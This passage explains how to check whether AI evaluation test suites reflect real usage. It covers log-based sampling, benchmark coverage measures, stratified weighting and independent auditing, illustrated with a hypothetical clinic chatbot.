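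A different calculation applies when the clinic has a specific use in mind. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends the *rule of three* for safety tests without failures. If something never happens in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. Kaur applies the rule to harmful replies, but it works equally well for kinds of use. If none of the 1,000 conversations mentions an overdose, conversations that do could still make up to 0.3% of traffic, or 150 of every 50,000.

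The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how broad the categories are. With only four broad kinds of use, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. With a separate category for every drug, it could be much higher than 4%. Sorting errors also affect the estimate, because a conversation with a strange label looks like a rare use. A tool that discards small clusters removes the uses that appear only once, which the estimate is based on, so the clinic would have to count them before applying its privacy filter.

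### Choosing tests from a month of traffic

A team with logs can also draw its tests from them. Random sampling keeps each type of request at its real share of use, but it can waste many tests on near-identical requests. The technology company T-Tech had this problem with an internal platform that serves more than 200 applications, because much of the traffic consists of fixed templates in which software changes only a name or a paragraph. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (September 2026), Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues describe how they select a varied but representative test set from about 100,000 queries a month.

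One sampling method hides the parts of each prompt that vary and groups prompts with nearly the same template. Within each group, it picks prompts whose variable parts differ as much as possible. The number of tests for a template is proportional to the square root of its number of requests, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many tests as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many.

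Tsymboi and colleagues measured variety by how much the wording of two prompts differs on average, from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far the sample had moved from real traffic in several respects:

| Sampling method | Variety | Distance in task type | Distance in prompt length | Distance in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
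| Maximum variety | 0.944 | 0.019 | 0.295 | 0.683 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.281 |

The template method produced slightly more variety than the method designed to maximise it, and stayed much closer to real traffic. The mix of services in its sample still clearly differs from the real one, so Tsymboi and colleagues are too generous in saying that the method improves coverage "without sacrificing representativeness". A team that knows how many requests each template receives can correct for the difference by weighting the results accordingly, as Zhao suggests for tests of failure-prone cases.

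The random sample's prompt lengths were a distance of 0.083 from those of the traffic it was drawn from, a difference that must be due to chance or to how the researchers measured it. A team that finds a distance of 0.08 between its tests and its logs should first check how far apart two random samples of the logs are.

### When a team has no logs of its own

Outside evaluators and teams that have not launched need another reference distribution, such as public conversations. In July 2026, Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests that developers use to test safety, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured how similar the texts were, first by their words and then by embeddings, rather than sorting the queries into kinds of use. The safety prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another,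 depending on the method, but only about 0.06 to the real queries.

The threefold difference is weaker evidence of a fault than it appears. Tests on any one subject will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Even a random sample of real questions about lab results would probably fail the same comparison. Text similarity measures also reflect how people write as well as what they want, so a physician's formal question about stomach pain could score as very different from a patient's casual one.

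Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, while safety tests are supposed to resemble attacks. The result shows that the two test sets don't represent everyday traffic, but they could still be close to what real attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also a biased sample of ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains more conversations in which people deliberately test a model's abilities and limits than Claude.ai does.

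However, Kaur also found that, by another measure of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries, which is harder to explain away. If both represented the same population of attacks, they should be closer together. So either at least one of them is missing a good part of that population, or they represent different kinds of attack.

For a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, evaluators can compare the test suite with the documents. Klearman and colleagues used this approach, which requires no users. Most of the NFCorpus clusters without test queries were about research methods, such as statistical models and clinical trial designs, and they covered more than 1,700 documents. But a topic that fills many documents may attract few questions. People looking for medical information may rarely ask about regression models, so these gaps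 matter only if the system's users include researchers.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), takes the reference from inside a model. The researchers, who first released the work in December 2025, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as football or polite refusal. To measure how well a benchmark covers a concept, the researchers fed its questions to the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded:

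Coverage of a concept = its total activation in the benchmark ÷ the average total activation of all concepts

A value of 1 means the concept gets average coverage. The researchers applied this measure to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and bias, using the features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten. These included regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Discussions of English Premier League football were among the best-covered concepts.

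The second missing concept is a useful finding because a health chatbot should often ask for more information before it answers. The method can also suggest gaps that no expert has named. But it weights every concept equally, however often people need it, and many concepts are irrelevant to a given benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect concepts the model doesn't represent. A model that has never learned about a new drug would have no feature for it, so the method would not show that the benchmark lacks a test about the drug.

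Category size also matters here. When the researchers repeated the analysis with features from a different model, the broad themes were similar, but the concepts did not match one to one. For example, Llama had a feature for explaining how long something takes, while the closest feature in the other model covered dates and number sequences in general.

A team can also start from its own list of uses and look for tests that match. BenchBrowser (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, March 2026) searches about 70,000 test questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When someone enters a use, a language model writes three example questions for it in different formats. The tool then finds existing questions with similar embeddings, and a model removes those clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

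Similar uses can produce very different results. A model judged 87% of the retrieved questions relevant to writing a function in Python, compared with 48% for Rust, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A team that builds software in Go could choose a model by its high score for "coding" and have almost no evidence of how well that model writes Go. A low percentage is a quick sign that tests are scarce, though these percentages are not shares of traffic or of the benchmarks.

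Ten practitioners checked the tool by making 4,260 judgements of relevance across 71 uses. Their average ratings were close to the model's for specific applications (0.74 and 0.75) and for new uses that practitioners had suggested (0.70 and 0.67). But for uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the model's ratings were much too high, averaging 0.88 against the practitioners' 0.58. The practitioners often disagreed with one another, mainly about whether a question was fully or only partly relevant.

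A test suite can include questions relevant to a use without showing how well a model handles that use. Some models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when completing passages on the same subject. Two teams whose tests cover the same uses could therefore choose different models if their tests have different formats.

BenchBrowser also can't suggest a use that nobody enters. The clinic's physicians would search for symptoms and medication, find plenty of questions, and conclude that they were well covered. The tool would be more useful after a Clio-style analysis, because someone could then enter the title of every cluster. Diddee and colleagues did something similar, taking many of their trial searches from Clio's published list of uses.

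### Real prompts with narrow scoring

Even a suite whose prompts all come from real users can measure the wrong thing if the scoring doesn't suit the task. Tsymboi and colleagues found that when a model compared pairs of answers in the same way for every task, its agreement with expert raters was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.85 with a separate method for each type of task.

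That change made the scores for single answers more accurate. Other properties appear only over a whole conversation, or depend on what the user can do with the answer. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether benchmarks score such properties. Two trained coders independently rated 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, such as whether a model clarifies vague requests, remembers what the user has said and helps the user check its answer. A benchmark got 0 for an aspect it did not score, 1 for one it covered partially and 2 for one it measured explicitly.

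WildBench is the clearest example, with partial credit for two of the eight aspects and none for the other six. It draws on more than a million records of real people using chatbots, and some of its tasks include several earlier turns of a conversation. But it scores only the model's next reply, using a checklist for each task. Suppose a patient at the clinic pastes in a potassium reading without mentioning a drug that affects it. A good chatbot might ask about medication first, but under a checklist for a single reply, that question could count as a failure to answer.

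Two other benchmarks show that the source of the prompts does not determine how much credit a benchmark gets. Chatbot Arena lets people talk with two models and vote for the better one, and it got partial credit for four aspects. Arena-Hard uses prompts selected from Chatbot Arena but a different scoring method, and it got partial credit for only one.

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. This matters a great deal for lay users, who often can't recognise a wrong medical answer. The researchers acknowledge that their list of aspects reflects their own view of what makes a good interaction. A benchmark with a low rating may also still be good at what it was built for. Adding more real prompts to these benchmarks would not fix the omission, because their scoring rules don't cover whether a reply helps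 the user check it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether a model's instructions affect how well its replies help users check them. They collected 180 conversations with three models under four sets of instructions, and coders rated the replies. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average rating from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. The clinic could therefore measure the wrong failure rate for every kind of use, even with complete coverage, if it tested real prompts on a model without its chatbot's instructions.

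## When past use is the wrong guide, and how to combine sources

Suppose the clinic now tests its chatbot with its real instructions, and its tests cover every kind of use in its logs, in the same proportions. The suite would match what patients asked in the past, which supporters of recorded use think is the best available guide to what patients will ask next. Critics reply that logs leave out many people and requests, and that the mix of uses can change before the next release. A use can also be common without being important.

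### What never reaches the logs

Even a careful study can leave out a lot of traffic. For OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues excluded people who had not let OpenAI use their data, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and conversations with attached files. They also excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history), employees' conversations, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

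These exclusions were reasonable, but they affect some uses more than others. If the clinic's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, it would probably use the API, so all of its conversations would be excluded. Patients who want help with lab results may upload a photo or a PDF, and someone in a personal crisis may prefer a Temporary Chat.

Business use is also growing quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of text the models produced for ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. In a sample of 973 organisations, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing in a given week, and many asked about legal or financial work. A law firm that weighted its tests by consumer conversations would be using the wrong usage data.

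The formula for the bias in what physicians hear from patients also gives the effect of such exclusions, with the chance of reaching the logs replacing the chance of asking a physician.

Suppose the clinic discards conversations with attachments, which removes 80% of those about lab results, and half the people in crisis choose a private mode that keeps no record:

| Kind of use | Real share | Chance of reaching the logs | Share in the logs |
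|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 40% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Medication questions | 20% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Reading lab results | 30% | 20% | 8.5% |
| Personal crises | 10% | 50% | 7.0% |

A random sample of these logs would give a failure rate of about 4.9%, but the true rate is 8.1%. The sample's figure is still closer than the physicians' 2.6%, and the sample contains every kind of use, so the clinic would at least learn that the omitted uses exist.

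Logs also contain nothing from people who have never used the product. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude use was 0.27 times what would be expected from the population in India, 0.2 times in Nigeria, and 4.6 times in Singapore. Coding tended to make up a larger share of use in countries with little use, so their logs may reflect what programmers ask more than what most people there would ask.

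Non-users can become users quickly. *PRISM-X* (2026) surveyed the same people in November 2023 and September 2025, and the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Logs from 2023 would contain no requests from almost a fifth of this group.

### Uses that disappear after failures

A chatbot's failures can also skew its logs. Patients who get a useless explanation of a lab result may not ask for another one. These requests then become rarer in the logs because the chatbot handles them badly, and a team that weights its tests by recorded use will give them less attention.

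Suppose each patient at the clinic keeps asking one kind of question, and half of all failures make the patient give up on the chatbot. After ten questions, the fraction of patients still asking is (1 − f/2)^10, where f is the failure rate for their kind of question. About 90% of patients with symptom questions would remain, compared with 46% of those with lab results and 35% of those in crisis. Questions about lab results would fall from 30% of traffic to about 20%, and questions from patients in crisis from 10% to 5%. The chatbot's overall failure rate would drop from 8.1% to 5.9%, even though its answers had not improved.

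Real logs show patterns like this, though the cause is uncertain. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 4 points after accounting for task, model, country and other factors. These people may have learned to use Claude better with experience. But Anthropic points out that its data exclude people who signed up long ago and then left, and these may be the people for whom Claude worked worst.

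In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Between the first and last quarters of their active days, people reduced the number of different purposes and subjects they used it for by roughly 10–30%. They may have given up on uses that failed or settled on the ones they liked, but Hicke and Tomlinson did not test which.

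OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as in their first 28 days, which seems to be evidence against this. But the count is cumulative, so it can't go down. Someone who tries a task once, gets a bad answer and never returns to it still raises the total.

People can only give up on a use if they notice the model failing, and patients often don't notice. The uses most likely to disappear from logs are therefore those where the model fails obviously, such as by refusing or producing an unreadable table.

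To find abandoned uses, a team has to ask people about them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked survey respondents who had experienced a type of failure how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. The clinic could ask a similar question of patients who have stopped using the chatbot.

### New abilities and new attacks

Old logs contain few requests for things the old model could not do, but people start making those requests when a new model can handle them. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), requests to create, analyse or find images and other media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. They are now the fastest-growing use.

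A new product can also change the form of a request. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) says that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out with tools. It warns that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Suppose the clinic lets its chatbot order repeat prescriptions. The chatbot could now order the wrong drug. Replaying old conversations would not reveal this failure, because none of them would lead the chatbot to place an order, but a pharmacist would probably think of it within minutes.

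Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't evidence that the method would survive a sudden change in what a model can do.

Attackers are a different problem because they choose requests that exploit the model's weaknesses. Most patients ask about a headache because they have one, regardless of how well the chatbot answers such questions. Someone trying to obtain dangerous instructions will drop a method that the developer has blocked and look for another, so the logs will contain many examples of the old method and few or none of the new one.

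An average failure rate also understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the logs will show a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need people or models that search for new attacks. Without the large public collection of real attacks that Kaur called for, outsiders have little evidence about how quickly attacks change.

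### How quickly the mix of uses changes

The evidence is better for ordinary use. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) tracked what people wanted from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, over 114 days in 2025. Anthropic's March report compared conversations held three months apart in its consumer app, Claude.ai, and its June report compared weekdays with weekends.

| Product | Comparison | Kind of use | Earlier share, or weekdays | Later share, or weekends |
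|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | June to September 2025 | Refining content | Under 22% | 28.5% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Weekdays and weekends | Personal use | About 35% | Just under 50% |

If work makes up the rest of the Claude.ai conversations, the total variation distance between November and February is 0.07. The distance between an ordinary Wednesday and the following Saturday is about twice as large. Requests about tax were also eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample of a few recent days can therefore be a worse guide to next month's use than a sample of several whole weeks from last quarter.

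Some of the change between November and February was also seasonal, because students in some countries were on winter break. The rest came partly from new users, who made more casual requests. Hicke and Tomlinson found the same cause in Bing Copilot, where simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% in six months. Individual users barely changed their habits, but people who joined later wanted different things from the start. The data are from 2024, but if the pattern still holds, a team could see early signs of future traffic by analyzing its newest users separately.

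The overall failure rate usually changes less than the mix of uses. If 7% of traffic moved from coursework, with a 4% failure rate, to personal use, with a 10% failure rate, the overall rate would rise by 7% of the 6-point difference, or 0.42 percentage points. The change in traffic also had a fairly small effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Old weights are therefore often good enough for a rough estimate.

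The kinds of tasks people use a model for seem to change more slowly than each task's share of use. Anthropic classified work tasks using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and found that almost all of those in its February sample had appeared in earlier samples. This suggests that past samples are a good guide to the common kinds of work, but a fixed list of occupational tasks can't show whether people have started using Claude for something that isn't part of anyone's job.

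Logs from a single product can also make it look as if people have lost interest in a use when they have moved it to another product. Programming became a smaller share of requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks in Claude.ai fell by 18%. But their share in Anthropic's API rose by 14%. *State of AI* (2026) likewise found that programming grew steadily through 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. People were evidently moving their programming from chat products to other tools.

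### Common uses, important uses and rare failures

Even complete and current logs don't show how much a use matters. They don't show how severe an error would be, and a use's share depends on whether you count messages or users. Chatterji and colleagues found that legal and regulatory work reached many ChatGPT Enterprise users in a given week but made up a relatively small share of messages. A test suite weighted by users would therefore give this work more space than one weighted by messages. Both counts are available from the logs, but someone has to decide which one the tests should follow.

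Rare failures are harder still. If a failure has rate r and an evaluator samples n conversations independently, the chance that it never appears is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a sample of 1 million, the expected number of failures, rn, is 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, e^(−rn) must be 0.05, so rn must be about 3. That requires a sample of about 3/r, or 30 million conversations. On a product with 100 million conversations a day, this failure would happen about ten times daily.

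A single appearance may not be enough for anyone to notice a failure, and the GPT-5.4 audit relied on at least ten. Williams and colleagues also allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to count. Under those conditions, the sample has to be about 20/r conversations instead of 3/r, where r is the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would require a sample of about 200 million.

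Expert knowledge can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a psychiatrist correctly predicts that the catastrophic failure occurs only in conversations about stopping a certain drug, which make up 0.1% of traffic. Within that group the failure rate is one in 10,000, so 30,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. The team could collect them by running a classifier that needs little compute over 30 million logged conversations and replaying only the matches. But if the psychiatrist is wrong about where the failure occurs, the 30,000 tests will find nothing and may make the team falsely confident.

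### Weighting expert tests by real use

*Stratified sampling* uses both kinds of knowledge. As Zhao and Gutjahr describe, the evaluator divides traffic into groups, tests the important ones more than their share of traffic warrants, and then weights each group's result by its real share. Williams and colleagues suggest it for future versions of deployment simulation but have not yet tried it.

Take the earlier example in which crisis messages make up 0.5% of traffic. The experts name this use as highly dangerous, and the logs supply its share. The evaluator tests 200 crisis messages and 800 other conversations:

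| Group | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 0.5% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 0.05% |
| Everything else | 99.5% | 800 | 16 | 2% | 1.99% |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% before weighting | 2.04% after weighting |

The raw rate of 3.6% is too high because crisis messages make up 20% of the tests but only 0.5% of traffic. The weighted rate of 2.04% estimates what users experience. Both failure rates in the table are worth publishing next to it, because readers can't tell from 2.04% alone that the chatbot fails one in ten people in crisis.

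The extra crisis tests make the estimate of the overall rate only slightly less precise. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations. With 200 crisis messages instead of about five, the evaluator can put the failure rate for crisis messages between about 6% and 14%.

For this to work, each conversation has to belong to exactly one group, so the evaluator must remove any crisis messages from the 800 others. The tests in each group must also be as difficult as the real conversations they represent. If psychiatrists wrote all 200 crisis messages, the chatbot might fail on them more or less often than it does with real people in crisis. The evaluator can check this by collecting all the real crisis messages in the logs and comparing the chatbot's failure rate on those with its failure rate on the psychiatrists' messages.

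An error in the share hardly affects the overall rate here. If crisis messages were really 1% of traffic, the weighted rate would be 2.08%, but the expected harm from them would be twice as high.

Weighting can't account for a use that the experts didn't think of and the logs don't contain, because that use has no test result and no known share of traffic. If such uses made up 1% of real traffic, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.0%, and the harm could be far greater than the tests suggest. For example, patients might ask the clinic's chatbot how to hide their drinking from their doctor. The doctors wouldn't hear about it, and the logs wouldn't contain it if the patients used a private mode.

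Ecologists estimate how many animals two separate surveys both missed, and a team could try the same method on uses. Suppose experts list 20 kinds of use, the logs contain 40, and 16 are on both lists. If the two lists were independent, the total would be about 20 × 40 / 16 = 50. The lists contain 44 different uses between them, so about six would be missing from both. But the lists are unlikely to be independent, because people may hide the same things from a doctor and from a chatbot that keeps records. The real number would then probably be higher than six. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this one is more useful for warning a team that it has missed some uses than for working out how many.

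The clinic could reduce the gap by interviewing patients who don't use the chatbot. After adding a new ability, it could release the chatbot to a small group first and check their conversations for uses nobody had listed.

### A test set from three sources

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, from the evaluation company Forum AI, describes a test set that combines sources in roughly this way. The company collects real prompts from places where people ask about a topic and keeps their wording mostly unchanged. Experts add situations that real questions rarely cover, and synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps. The company labels each prompt by subject, type of task and complexity, so it can see which combinations have no tests.

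The company's first application is AI reporting of news and politics, where the real prompts come from forums and social media rather than chatbot logs. This is a sensible choice for an outside evaluator, but people may ask a chatbot things they would not post in public. Forum posts can show how people phrase a political question, but not how often they ask an AI model that question.

Forum AI aims to keep 65% of the test set the same from one round to the next and to refresh the rest as the field changes. The stable part lets evaluators compare models over time, and the refreshed part covers new events and uses. A single combined score could make a model look worse just because the new prompts are harder. Suppose a model gets 80% on the stable part and 60% on the rest, for a total of 73%. If the same model gets only 50% on the next, harder set of new prompts, the total drops to 69.5%. Reporting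 the two scores separately would show that only the score on the new prompts fell.

The paper reports evidence for its scoring method but not for its mixture of sources. Experts agreed fairly well with each other, and an automated judge agreed fairly well with them. For instance, two experts who judged whether answers were politically neutral had an agreement of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched experts much better with their guidance than without it. These results don't show that three sources find more failures than one, that the mixture resembles real use, or that 65% is a better figure than 50% or 80%.

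Evaluators could test the mixture with a fairly simple experiment. Before a model's release, they would build and fix four suites of the same size, one from each source and one from all three. They could then check which suite found the most serious failures that later appeared in real use, and which came closest to the real failure rates. This comparison would require access to the logs.

### Who can check coverage

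Outsiders can check a developer's coverage only if they know both what the tests contain and what people ask. Developers usually hold the data on what people ask, and sometimes keep their tests secret too. Forum AI also keeps its test sets private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this prevents the public from checking what the tests omit.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate themselves, just as companies cannot audit their own accounts. Forum AI has an interest in this argument because it offers independent evaluations. The argument is still a good one for coverage, because a developer that reports 95% coverage has chosen the categories, the traffic to include and the tests, and each choice can raise the figure.

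Outsiders can get some information from published totals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) lets anyone download figures on how people used ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026, including monthly shares for different work activities. Outsiders could use these figures to find that a general test suite has far too few writing tasks. But the categories are too broad to show whether the suite should test how a model reads a potassium level. OpenAI also says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex.

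People can also donate their own conversations. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers built a tool that lets people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories and see an analysis of their habits in return. Because the histories covered a period of time, the researchers could see that participants increasingly asked models to make decisions for them or interpret situations. Donations can cover several companies' models and don't require a developer's permission. However, this study accepted only people who regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had more than 50 conversations, so it excluded those who tried one briefly and gave up. Donors may also hold back their most private conversations.

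Public collections such as WildChat have a similar bias. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users resembled the most active Bing Copilot users more than occasional ones. Among the least active users of each, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations but 5.1% of Copilot conversations. An outsider who used WildChat as the reference distribution could wrongly conclude that a test suite for the general public needed more programming questions.

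None of these substitutes is as good as the developer's own records, so the best check would use those records but let an independent evaluator design the comparison. The evaluator could write the categories and give them to the developer, which would sort its conversations and return only the share in each category. The evaluator would then sort its tests into the same categories and calculate the coverage. Neither side would have to show the other its conversations or tests. Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups already works partly like this, though Anthropic reviews the results before it shares them.

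The evaluator would still have to trust the developer's sorting. To check it, the evaluator could mix in artificial conversations whose categories only the evaluator knows, and count how many the developer sorts correctly. Developers could also publish forecasts before a release and the real rates afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose. Everyone could then see large errors, although the developer would still measure the real rates itself.

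The clinic is in a better position than most outsiders because it can see its own patients' conversations with its chatbot. It can discover that people are pasting in lab results without OpenAI's or Anthropic's logs. To do so, it needs permission to use the records and someone to read a sample of them. It also needs a way to hear from patients who stopped asking the chatbot questions.
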